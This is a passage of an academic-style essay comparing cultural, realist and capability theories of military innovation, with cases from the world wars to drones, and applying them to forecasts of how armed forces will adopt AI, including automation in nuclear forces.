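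| British submarine meets the *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German submarine meets the *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| British use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| German use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture matches all seven outcomes. Traditional organisation theory predicts escalation in every case and matches three outcomes. Friction and the security dilemma each make a clear prediction in six cases and match the outcome in two of them.

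In the submarine cases, the deciding factor was how crews had been trained. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain had orders to spare passenger ships, the evening was clear, and he was close enough to see that the ship had no guns. But Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had trained his crews to attack trade and never miss an opportunity. Hitler and the head of the navy were convinced that no U-boat could be responsible, and only Dönitz thought it quite possible that one was.

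The Royal Navy revered battleships and did not train its submariners to attack merchant ships. Its first submarine attack of the war was also a mistake, but the victim was another British submarine, the *Oxley*, and British crews had prepared to hunt submarines. That December, the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. The *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as international law required, but a German aircraft chased the submarine off. The *Salmon*'s captain attributed his restraint to his orders, but U-30's captain had similar orders, so orders alone can't explain why the two men behaved differently.

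In the bombing cases, Legro compares how Germany and Britain responded to each other's raids. British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly by accident, and Germany did not retaliate. Its air force, the Luftwaffe, had prepared mainly to support armies in the field. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. He had long doubted that bombing civilians would win a war, but the RAF had spent twenty years preparing for little else and was lobbying for permission.

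Gas suited neither the British nor the German army. British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it, and German officers thought it would slow their advance. Both sides therefore found reasons to overlook incidents that could have served as a pretext for using it. Polish troops used mustard gas against German soldiers at a bridge in 1939, and the German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish leadership had not ordered it. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 people died, and the Allies covered up the cause.

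These cases are strong evidence against a purely national explanation. German submariners broke a limit that German airmen kept, and in Britain the reverse happened. A single "German" or "British" attitude to force could not have produced both results. But Legro also traces the Luftwaffe's preferences to a "land-oriented" German strategic culture, so if he is right, national culture partly explains the service's culture.

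The perfect score is less impressive because Legro assigned the predictions decades after the events. The table also omits an obvious rival explanation for the absence of gas, each side's fear of retaliation. In 1942, for example, British commanders ignored evidence that Japan was using gas in China, partly because India was vulnerable to gas attacks. Legro replies that they still refused to accept such evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. This helps his case, but it is only one episode. A comment on the publisher's page for Legro's book on the same subject raises the further problems of whose preferences shape state policy and where those preferences come from.

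### A conscription law and the French army

Kier addresses the first of these problems by studying politicians and soldiers together. She wants to explain why the French army, which in the 1920s planned to attack Germany, went to war in 1939 with a rigidly defensive doctrine.

The usual explanation for France's later defensive doctrine is the slaughter of the First World War, especially at Verdun. Kier objects that French generals drew several lessons from that war. For most of the 1920s, senior commanders such as Ferdinand Foch argued that fortifications should serve as a base for attacks, and French war plans called for an offensive that would cut Germany in two.

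In her account, the change came from a political decision. The French Left feared that long-serving professional soldiers would obey reactionary officers and turn against the republic. The Right wanted such soldiers to keep order at home. In 1928 the Left and its allies cut conscription to one year, for reasons that had little to do with Germany. The army objected but had to design a doctrine for the soldiers it would get.

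French officers believed that only professionals could carry out an offensive. They thought young conscripts could fight only "methodically", under tight control and on a fixed timetable, so an army of one-year conscripts had to be defensive. Nothing else forced them to conclude this. They knew about mechanised warfare, and money was available, since in 1936 the government added five billion francs to the nine billion the army had requested.

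Kier also checks whether the belief was sincere, since officers might have exaggerated the weakness of conscripts to get longer service. Before the First World War, French intelligence reported that Germany would put young troops and reservists in its front line. French commanders did not believe that such troops could attack, so they underestimated the German offensive by twenty corps, or at least 680,000 men. The army had no reason to deceive itself about the size of an enemy attack, which suggests that the belief was sincere. Charles de Gaulle's campaign for armoured divisions in the 1930s is further evidence, because he insisted on 100,000 professionals serving for six years although he knew that parliament would refuse them.

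Kier's argument implies a conditional forecast. In 1927, an analyst who knew what French officers thought of conscripts would still have expected an offensive doctrine, because the officers were planning one. Once parliament shortened the term of service, the same analyst could have predicted the change. According to Kier, service culture will dominate doctrine if a country's politicians broadly agree on the army's place in society, as they did in Britain. If they disagree, as in France, the political dispute will limit which doctrines the service can choose.

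In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch argues that France and Britain lost in 1940 because they failed to execute their doctrines effectively, not because the doctrines were wrong. Kier could be right about where the French doctrine came from even if Porch is right about the defeat. Their dispute matters for forecasting because what a service will write in its manuals is easier to predict than how well it will fight.

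### The American drone arsenal

The most detailed application of this approach to recent weapons is the book *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), in which the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald ask why the United States bought the uncrewed weapons it did. They count mines, torpedoes and missiles as uncrewed weapons, as well as drones. By the 2010s, large remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator and the Reaper dominated the American arsenal, while mines had hardly changed and long-range missiles had received less attention.

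Schneider and MacDonald consider two simpler explanations. One is that technology determined which weapons were built, but radios and computers could have guided many other weapons. The other is that states with more money and industry get more uncrewed weapons. That may explain how many the United States has, but not why it chose aircraft over mines, or why the Air Force, a service led by pilots, did the most to adopt uncrewed aircraft.

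To find out, they followed decisions from idea to budget. According to *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare*, a New Books Network interview page that uses an earlier title of the book, they interviewed senior decision-makers and read doctrine, military writings and historical sources. They then used process tracing, which means reconstructing the steps that led to an outcome and checking whether the proposed cause was at work in each. Their explanation has three main parts.

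**Military revolutions.** Some officials believed that military technology advances in leaps and that whoever exploits a leap first will win. The most influential was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. His office envisioned a network of sensors and long-range weapons for fighting another great power. Officials who believed in these leaps favoured missiles and other precision munitions, and their view gained ground after the 1991 Gulf War.

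After Vietnam, many officials concluded that the American public would not tolerate heavy losses. Uncrewed weapons let them use force without risking American lives. This belief prevailed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as the United States spent years hunting small groups of militants. Drones suited that task because they could loiter overhead and strike precisely.

Each service favoured weapons that fitted its idea of itself. As defence budgets fell between the world wars, the US Navy gave mines and torpedoes lower priority than aircraft, submarines and carriers, and it had to catch up when the Second World War began. The Air Force, by contrast, took over drone missions it might have been expected to resist, because it was insecure about its status as an independent service.

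These beliefs needed people to turn them into weapons. Schneider and MacDonald stress the role of policy entrepreneurs, who promote an idea for years and push it through when a war or crisis creates an opening. Once a programme has money, contractors and trained crews, it becomes harder to abandon. The Hoover Institution, where Schneider works, summarises this part of their argument with the terms "critical junctures" and "path dependencies".

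This produced an arsenal suited to the last war. Robert Coventry, who reviewed the book for the CIA journal Studies in Intelligence (2026), finds this part of the argument exceptional. He agrees that American drones are poorly suited to a war like the one in Ukraine, where it helps to have weapons cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

Reviewers are less sure about the causes. Wes Hutto, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, finds the causal process "somewhat ambiguous". The book gives individual champions a large role, but their ideas stagnated when those ideas did not suit the current war. Hutto suspects that Vietnam, the Gulf War and the wars after 2001 caused much of what the book attributes to beliefs. Coventry objects mainly that the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the successful use of long-range surveillance drones, including the Predator.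 Comparing the CIA with the Air Force would have tested the importance of service identity directly, since the two used the same aircraft but had very different traditions.

The Air Force explanation is also hard to use in a forecast. A service of pilots might reject drones because they threaten its pilots' role, but an insecure service might accept them to keep a rival from getting them. An analyst in 1995 could have known that the Air Force was both and predicted either outcome. Kier's evidence makes prediction harder still, because it shows that insecurity does not always lead a service to seize the mission that would protect it. Between the wars, the French air force fought bitterly for its independence but gave only half-hearted support to strategic bombing, the doctrine most likely to secure that independence.

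### What this view expects for AI

On this view, a service would adopt AI fastest where it doesn't threaten the job that earns officers command and respect. An air force would welcome software that schedules repairs, sorts images or flies a drone under a pilot's direction well before it accepted fighters that need no pilots. A navy would buy AI to defend its warships before it bought thousands of cheap uncrewed boats, because the boats would compete for money with the ships its officers hope to command.

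A service will probably accept AI that replaces its core role mainly when it expects to lose the role otherwise. Suppose an army starts buying long-range drones to hit targets that the air force considers its own. The air force might drop its objections and ask to run the programme, though it would probably still prefer large, capable aircraft to cheap expendable ones. Hutto notes that the US Air Force took on drone missions only to a limited extent, and chose aircraft that could also serve its traditional purposes. We can test this forecast by checking whether the air force changed its position after the army's first budget request.

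Kier's work suggests looking at what officers believe about their own soldiers. An army that thinks short-service conscripts cannot handle complex equipment may reserve AI for professional units. Another army may see AI as a way to make conscripts useful after a few months of training. If both governments shortened conscription, the two armies might respond in opposite ways.

Legro's cases bear on how a state responds to an accident. Suppose two states have agreed to keep autonomous weapons away from cities, but a software fault causes one state's drones to attack a city. If the other state's air force has built its plans around similar weapons, its officers will tend to treat the attack as deliberate and press for a reply in kind. If the officers dislike such weapons, they are more likely to accept that the attack was a mistake. This is one of the few forecasts here about conduct in war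 rather than purchases.

The theory is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models than to drones. A model that drafts orders and summarises intelligence replaces staff work, which every service does and few officers consider central to their profession, so the theory gives little reason to expect resistance. Such models might therefore spread through headquarters with much less argument than a pilotless fighter would cause, even though they could influence many more decisions.

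Analysts also have to decide whose attitudes to measure. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) discusses earlier research in which Schneider and MacDonald interviewed and surveyed the troops who direct air strikes and found that they preferred aircraft with pilots on board. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, replied in *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) that troops would learn to trust drones. But the United States had already bought large numbers of drones despite the distrust. The views of officers who control budgets and promotions matter more for forecasting purchases than those of the people who will use the equipment. The appointment of generals who spent their whole careers with uncrewed aircraft would be a good sign that an air force has changed.

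### When budgets and wars override a service

One objection is that services do not get to decide, because governments set their budgets and wars force them to do things they dislike. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (first published in 1984), Posen (2014) covers the same period as Kier and finds that the balance of power between states explains doctrine better than the interests of military organisations do.

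The evidence on budgets is mixed. Falling budgets forced the US Navy to make cuts between the wars, but its officers' priorities helped determine that it cut torpedoes and mines. Kier also finds that services do not simply choose the doctrine that would bring them the most money. The British army was short of funds between the wars and had led the development of mechanised warfare in the 1920s. An offensive doctrine built on tanks might have won it a larger budget, but it chose a defensive one. On the other hand, the French parliament overruled its army on the length of service, which mattered deeply to the officers. A government willing to confront its generals can override their culture, although the generals will then implement the decision in their own way.

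Wars are a more serious problem for the theory. The British submarine force showed restraint in 1939, as Legro's argument predicts, but he reports in a footnote that Britain was attacking German merchant ships without restriction by the spring of 1940. The Royal Navy's culture delayed the change by about half a year compared with Germany but did not prevent it. An analyst relying on service culture would have correctly predicted which navy would escalate first, but would have been wrong about how Britain would be fighting a year into the war.

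We should expect something similar with AI. A service's dislike of autonomous weapons might delay them for many years in peacetime, when few people outside the service are pressing for them. In a major war, the delay could shrink to months. A forecast based on service culture therefore depends partly on a forecast of war, which the theory does not provide. An analyst in August 2001 who perfectly understood the US Air Force's insecurities would still have had no reason to expect it to need so many Predators soon.

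## The view that threat and capability are enough

Realists would start from the war that could not be predicted from service culture. In their view, a defence ministry watches its enemies, works out what it can afford and buys accordingly, whatever its officers would prefer. A forecaster who accepts this needs evidence about threats and means, much of which is public, including force counts, budgets and industrial statistics. Analysts can agree on this kind of evidence, such as how many missiles a neighbour has, even when they disagree about what Sunzi meant.

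### Danger and reluctant generals

In his study of military doctrine between the world wars, Posen explains how danger leads to new weapons and methods. He argues that military organisations, left to themselves, prefer offensive doctrines, avoid innovation and pay little attention to their government's foreign policy. Civilians usually put up with this because military planning is technical and fighting the generals is politically risky. But when a serious threat appears, ministers fear defeat more than they fear their own officers, so they intervene, often with help from an unorthodox officer who knows where the service is weak.

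British air defence is his best-known example. The RAF had built itself around bombing, and in 1937 its leaders still wanted to put bombers first. Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, pressed for fighters instead, partly because they were cheaper. In 1940 British fighters, guided by radar, held off the Luftwaffe. An observer who knew only the RAF's culture would have predicted more bombers, but one who followed German rearmament and the alarm it caused in the British cabinet might have predicted the shift to fighters.

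Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gave the ministers less credit. RAF officers had worked on air defence since the 1920s, so he argued that civilians only sped up an innovation the service had already begun. If Rosen is right, a threat mainly affects how fast a state adopts a method, and a forecaster also needs to know which methods officers have prepared. For AI, this makes small experimental units worth watching, because a frightened government will probably expand what those units already have.

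Posen's argument implies that an air force that has resisted pilotless fighters for a decade will begin buying them soon after its government has a serious scare, and that civilians will give the order. The theory would lose support if the air force changed its mind in a quiet period, or if the government did nothing after a rival deployed such aircraft.

The form of the response is harder to forecast. Posen attributes France's defensive doctrine partly to its search for allies, since France hoped Britain would share the burden of fighting Germany. Kier attributes the same doctrine to a quarrel over conscription. On either account, the German threat alone would not have been enough to predict the doctrine. A threatened state today might buy autonomous weapons, or it might rely on an ally for protection and buy none.

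### Copying the most successful military

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the late Cold War, thought competition would narrow states' military choices. Falling behind risks defeat, so he expected states to copy the military methods of the most capable power. Armies with very different traditions should therefore come to resemble each other.

João Resende-Santos tested this on South America in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007). Chile hired German instructors in the 1880s, after Germany had beaten France. Its rival Argentina did the same around the turn of the century. Brazil, which had also looked to Germany as a model, brought in a French mission after Germany lost the First World War. This sequence is hard to explain by anything peculiar to Chilean, Argentine or Brazilian culture.

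Imitation is a reasonable default forecast for military AI too, and many armed forces, including China's, study American practice closely. But imitators need to know who the winner is. Brazil copied France, one of the victors of 1918, but France collapsed in 1940. No war has yet shown whose use of advanced AI works best, so general staffs can reasonably disagree about whom to copy.

States may also copy other militaries for the wrong reasons. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* cites Theo Farrell's finding that the Irish Army after independence imitated stronger armies even where this did not serve its interests. Horowitz suggests that some air forces may similarly keep a few advanced crewed aircraft when swarms of cheap drones would be more useful. So when a small state copies a large one, the motive could be competition, as Waltz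 thought, or a shared idea of what a proper military looks like. One way to tell these motives apart is to check whether the copied equipment helps against the enemy the state faces.

### Desch's challenge

In 1998 Desch challenged the new cultural research from a realist position. He argued that a case supports a cultural theory only if realism predicts a different outcome, and that many of the published cases failed this requirement. His article covered the work of Johnston, Kier and Legro, among others, and studies of post-war Germany and Japan. For example, scholars attributed German and Japanese restraint to antimilitarist beliefs, but both countries also lived under American protection and had less need of large forces. The Ming case, discussed earlier, has the same problem.

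Desch allowed that culture might explain why states are sometimes slow to respond to a change in the balance of power, and why some act against their own interests and suffer for it. He also thought culture might have a considerable effect of its own where power and threat point to no particular policy. He concluded that cultural theories could supplement realist ones but would not replace them.

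John Duffield, Theo Farrell and Richard Price disputed this conclusion in *Isms and Schisms* (1999), an exchange of letters that includes Desch's response. Much of the disagreement is about which theory bears the burden of proof. If realism is the default, an outcome that both theories predict does not count as evidence for the culturalist. But realism contains several theories. One realist expects a threatened state to arm and another expects it to rely on an ally, so someone can usually find a realist explanation after the event. A fair comparison would require both sides to state their predictions beforehand.

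Desch's exceptions also apply to much of the AI question. Advanced AI is new, so delays matter, and states are still unsure how best to use it, so power and threat leave several policies open. Even on his terms, culture could matter more here than it did for, say, the number of tanks in Central Europe. But the exceptions help a forecaster only if they can be recognised in advance, and it is easiest to tell that a state is acting against its interests after it has lost.

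### The cost of buying and the cost of changing

A government may see a threat clearly and still be unable to respond. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory addresses this problem with two variables: how much money an innovation requires, and how much the armed forces must change to use it.

Money includes the price of each unit and whether the technology has a commercial market, which usually lowers prices and helps it spread. Organisational change is harder to measure. Horowitz looks at whether an innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task, and whether it threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force. He also expects older organisations, and those that spend little on experiments, to find change more difficult. The two variables give four combinations:

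| | Little organisational change | Major organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Many states adopt quickly, and the first adopter's lead is short | Newer and more flexible forces adopt first, while established ones lag although they could pay |
| **High cost** | Rich states adopt, and others look for allies or cheap countermeasures | Few states adopt, slowly, and the first adopter keeps its lead for a long time |

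Horowitz treats nuclear weapons as expensive but fairly easy for a military to absorb. Suicide bombing is inexpensive, but some established militant groups could not reconcile it with their way of operating. Carrier warfare requires both a lot of money and major organizational change. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its commitment to battleships led it to see carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only beginning to become competent.

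States that cannot adopt an innovation must still respond to it. *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation in which Horowitz developed the theory, lists countering the innovation, forming an alliance and moving towards neutrality as alternatives. The theory fills a gap in Posen's account, because an innovation's cost and the organisational change it requires help predict which response a threatened state will choose.

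Different uses of AI belong in different cells of the table. Image recognition has a large commercial market and speeds up work that intelligence staffs already do. Horowitz used Project Maven, an American programme for analysing drone footage, as an example of AI that threatens no important military career. By contrast, an air force that relied on swarms of thousands of drones would need fewer pilots, new training and new routes to promotion, even if each drone were cheap. The US Navy had the X-47B, a demonstrator for a stealthy, armed drone that could land on carriers by itself, but chose to buy a drone that refuels crewed fighters instead.

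Costs also depend on whether a state trains a model or only uses it. The 2018 article stresses that training an advanced algorithm takes expensive computing hardware, while running it takes much less. If rich states and companies train the models and others can buy or copy them, military AI could spread widely and narrow the gap between strong and weak states. This is less likely if commercial AI proves hard to adapt for war.

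The article dealt with narrow AI, systems built for one kind of task. General-purpose models make the theory harder to apply because a headquarters can license a model to summarise reports and later use it to coordinate an attack. The second use might cost little more, but it would require commanders to give up much more control. The theory therefore suggests that general-purpose models will spread quickly through offices and slowly into command. Scholars of service culture would expect the same, so if this prediction proved correct, it would not favour either theory.

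### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that imitating the leading power's weapons has also become harder over time. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though it had a huge industrial economy and could steal designs by hacking.

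They attribute the difference to the complexity of modern weapons. A stealth fighter contains so many closely connected parts that a small change to one can cause problems elsewhere. Engineers learn to solve these problems through years of design and testing. Much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint, so a thief who obtains the drawings still lacks that knowledge. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give a similar example from aircraft engines, where Chinese defence firms still trailed the leading producers despite government support.

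How far this argument applies to AI is uncertain. A trained model is a file, so someone who steals it has a working copy, while someone who steals the plans for an engine still has to build it. But a military system also needs sensors, radio links, data about the enemy and protection against jamming and deception. A state might match a rival's best language model within months but take many years to match a network that finds targets and assigns weapons to them. Analysts who use this argument should therefore forecast the spread of models separately from that of the weapons built around them.

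### Electricity in Britain and Russia

Other scholars doubt that copying particular weapons is the main problem. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and has its largest effects only when people redesign other things around it. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

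Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to gain in a similar way, through many small improvements and more productive arms factories. These gains depend on electricians, suppliers and training colleges, most of which are in the civilian economy. Countries with a broad industrial base in the technology should therefore benefit most, even if others invent some of the best devices.

Their main comparison is between Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military was enthusiastic about electricity. It sponsored research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them, and in 1904 it pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical firms and depended on imported transformers and measuring instruments. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its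 two main armies had only twenty-five telephones. German forces could read the Russians' marching orders in poorly protected messages, and captured 100,000 men.

Ding and Dafoe then consider whether organisation or culture could explain Russia's failure. They use submarines as a check, because submarines were new and disruptive but had few uses outside naval warfare. Russia had eighteen diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best were as good as foreign ones. If Russian officers had been generally hostile to new technology, or if the economy had been too weak to support it, the submarines should have been poor as well.

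This is one of the few attempts in this literature to separate culture from capability, but it compares the army, which lost at Tannenberg, with the navy, which ran the submarines. Service cultures can differ within one country, as Legro found in Germany, so a capable navy does not show that the army's culture was harmless. The comparison is better evidence against an explanation based on a single Russian strategic culture.

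Another of their examples points to organisational culture. The United States had a strong electrical industry, but its navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully. Captains disliked radio because it let officials ashore interfere with how they ran their ships. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and presidential orders to overcome their resistance, much as Posen would expect. A broad industrial base made modern radio possible, but the officers' beliefs affected when the navy adopted it.

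Ding and Dafoe used the precedent of electricity to forecast in 2021 that the most important effects of AI on military power might not arrive until around the 2050s. The date depends heavily on that one precedent, and they acknowledge evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity. The delay may also be shorter because AI agents, unlike electricity, can do some of the work that slows adoption, namely writing and adapting software. They can do less about procurement rules and officers who dislike interference.

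Ding took the argument further in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy has mattered more for national power than inventing it. On this view, an analyst should count ordinary engineers who can adapt AI to many tasks and pay less attention to which country has the most famous laboratory.

Capability theorists disagree about which states will catch up. In Horowitz's scenario of rapid commercial spread, a middle-income state with a capable army but few AI engineers could close much of the gap by buying or copying software. Ding and Dafoe would expect the same state to acquire some good systems, as Russia did with its mines, but to fall behind overall. Gilli and Gilli would expect it to have the most trouble with the most complex weapons. These forecasts use no cultural evidence, and an analyst could check them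 against the same armed forces in 2030.

### Forecasts on the five outcomes

None of these scholars forecasts all five outcomes that make up the militarization of AI, so the table gives the predictions that seem to follow from their assumptions.

| Outcome | Threat model | Capability model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and amount of buying | Purchases rise after a scare or a rival's success | States with money and a broad AI industry buy most, but cheap commercial software spreads widely |
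| First tasks | Those that close the most dangerous gap with the main enemy | Those that need little reorganisation, such as sorting images and planning supplies |
| Delegation to machines | More where there is little time to react or the enemy may cut communications | More where a state can test the software well or is short of soldiers |
| Doctrine and organisation | The state copies the most successful military, with civilians forcing change in a crisis | New doctrine arrives well after the equipment, and sooner in young or flexible forces |
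| Limits accepted | Only those that bind rivals too and that the state can verify | The state gives up what it cannot build and resists limits where it leads |

The models are most useful when they predict different things for different states. South Korea and Canada are both rich and technically advanced, but only South Korea has a hostile army on its border. South Korea has developed a semi-autonomous gun, the SGR-A1, to guard the demilitarised zone. A threat model would predict that South Korea will delegate more than Canada in border defence, while a capability model would predict a smaller difference in office software, which both can afford.

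Population also matters. Horowitz notes that wealthy countries with few potential recruits, such as Australia, have a strong incentive to replace soldiers with machines. This prediction is clear and measurable, but it applies to so many rich countries that it won't do much to distinguish between them.

A government can also fear its own people. Johnston's three questions about force could not show whether a ruler who feared a coup would delegate more or less to machines. Horowitz expects autocrats to find automation attractive because it reduces their reliance on people they don't trust. A capability theorist might reply that such rulers also avoid the experiments and independent testing that would make the machines reliable, so they would want to delegate more than they safely could. Researchers who study which governments acquire drones have had to consider regime type as well as money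 and enemies.

The predictions about limits are the least certain, because a treaty signature does not show why a state signed. The threat model predicts that states under pressure will abandon limits that do not bind their enemies. If a threatened and technically capable state kept such a limit for years, that would be strong evidence that something other than threat and capability mattered.

### Nuclear states that doubt they could retaliate

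The most specific forecast about delegation concerns nuclear weapons. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) predict that the less confident a state is that its second-strike capability is secure, the more willing it will be to use risky forms of automation in its nuclear forces. A second-strike capability is secure if the state could absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

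The reasoning starts from the fact that an early-warning system can report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is. A state with well-protected submarines can wait for confirmation because it could retaliate even after a missed warning. A state that might lose its whole arsenal in the first hour can't safely wait, so it has more reason to speed up its warning system with AI, deploy uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles, or arrange for retaliation that doesn't depend on its leaders surviving. Each of these measures makes a disarming attack less likely to succeed but increases the danger of an accident.

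Several cases fit the pattern. According to former Soviet officers, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how automatic it was, but most describe roughly the same sequence:

1. Officers would switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors would look for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
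3. If the system detected them, it would check for contact with the General Staff.
4. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, perhaps fifteen minutes to an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker.
5. Those officers could fire rockets that would transmit launch codes to the surviving missiles.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have deterred the Americans. Its purpose was apparently to reassure Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow anyway, they would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

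Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, also fits this view. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as a response to American missile defences, which Russian leaders feared could help neutralise their deterrent. Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, and China was investing in AI to help its forces recognise an attack quickly. The United States has been more confident of its second strike, and the general in charge of its nuclear bomber force said in 2016 that he wanted people on board the new bomber.

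These examples helped Horowitz and colleagues form the forecast, so they cannot also count as a test of it. A test would need later decisions about risky automation in particular, since Horowitz and colleagues think some automation makes nuclear forces safer, for instance by giving leaders more time to decide.

The forecast is about what is more likely, and some people in confident states are worried. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which sets out the dispute over automating nuclear forces, quotes the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. They argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based automated response system to maintain deterrence. An American decision to build one would count against the forecast unless American confidence had fallen first.

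### Beliefs inside the threat and capability models

That condition is the main difficulty. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, many of them on submarines. An outsider counting weapons would have judged its second-strike capability secure. But Soviet leaders feared an American surprise attack, and Perimeter fits the forecast because of that fear.

Soviet intelligence made the fear worse. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send information that agreed with what the leadership already believed, and the program then produced alarming results that seemed to confirm the belief. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them trust its numbers more. In 1983 Moscow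 reportedly raised the readiness of some forces because it thought a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be cover for a real attack.

A realist can accept all of this. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats, not just to power, and that a state is more threatening when others think its intentions are aggressive. But those perceptions also need explaining. Schlesinger thought the German invasion of 1941 had shaped Soviet missile programmes, and memory of it may also have made a surprise attack seem more likely to Soviet leaders forty years later. If so, culture affected the perceived threat that realists use to explain Soviet policy.

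Organisational capacity also depends partly on beliefs. Horowitz considers what a force sees as its main task, and Legro and Kier study almost the same thing under the name of culture. Either approach could explain the Royal Navy's attachment to battleships. Horowitz says that arguments about organisational and strategic culture are generally consistent with his own, but warns that they can become circular.

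His theory faces the same risk if an analyst infers an army's lack of organisational capacity from its failure to adopt AI. As with culture, analysts can avoid this by using indicators that exist before the army adopts or rejects AI, such as the age of the organisation, its spending on research and whether specialists in new fields win promotion. These indicators measure part of what culturalists mean by culture, and analysts can use them without interpreting a nation's history. Because they describe particular services, they bring organisational culture back into the explanation more than national strategic culture.

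Forecasters can treat perceived threat in a similar way. They can observe that a government has put missiles on higher alert, bought more mobile launchers or started training leaders to evacuate without knowing why it feels insecure. For a forecast covering the next year or two, they may not need a separate account of culture. But many of those leaders will be gone by 2035, and a forecaster looking that far ahead needs a reason to think their successors will fear the same things.

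## Can the theory be shown wrong?

Strategic culture theory holds that officers and officials teach their beliefs to the people who replace them. A forecaster who relies on the theory should know what would count as evidence against it. Critics have long complained that claims about strategic culture are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them. This complaint combines four different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

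### Four faults behind one complaint

One fault is circularity. Johnston found that first-generation definitions count behaviour as part of the culture that is supposed to explain it. The case studies that followed the 2005 workshop began from a definition that also includes behaviour, which Johnson gives as shared "beliefs, assumptions, and modes of behavior". Gray conceded in 2006 that theory is hard to build when culture is both input and output, and added, "But, so what!"

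A description of a culture can also be so rich that some part of it fits any outcome. In the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's 2006 curriculum, the Russia specialist Fritz Ermarth found "defensiveness bordering on paranoia" in Russian foreign policy alongside "assertiveness bordering on pugnacity". He may well be right, but as with Johnston's three strands in China, one or the other will fit almost any decision. Stevens also finds two tendencies in China, but he reduces this problem by assigning the defensive one to strategy and the offensive one to tactics. A long Chinese war of conquest would count against his reading, and so would a campaign in which Chinese commanders waited passively for the enemy.

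According to the theory, beliefs about force last, but when a prediction fails, the theory's users may say that the culture has changed or gone dormant. In the early 1990s, most Russians accepted that their country should join the West and that the United States was a source of help. Ermarth wrote that the traditional strategic culture had gone into "hibernation". He had some evidence, because resentment at the Soviet collapse survived among officers, the security services and nationalist politicians. Without such evidence, someone could defend any claim about a culture by saying it was hibernating whenever behaviour didn't fit the claim.

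Ermarth also describes Russian leaders as averse to risk. He treats the invasion of Afghanistan as a miscalculation by cautious men, and says much the same of the missiles Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962. An analyst could explain the 2022 invasion of Ukraine the same way. But very little evidence could disprove the claim that Russian leaders avoid risks except when they misjudge them.

Overdetermination is a different fault. An overdetermined prediction can be clear and can fail, but its success does little to show which theory is right. Besides cases where realism predicts the same result, Desch's paper in Stone and colleagues' record of the workshop lists three other kinds of case that culturalists had relied on but that could not show which theory was right: those that best suited their theories, those where the cultural reading was open to dispute, and those where it was too early to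 know the outcome. Much of the evidence on military AI still belongs in the last group.

### Twomey's critique

*Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security* (Twomey, 2008) makes the fullest case against national strategic culture. Twomey wrote when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had made culture fashionable in Washington. The Pentagon's 2006 defence review mentioned cultural awareness eighteen times. He feared that officials would trust research on national strategic culture, the weakest research on culture, because the research in neighbouring areas was good.

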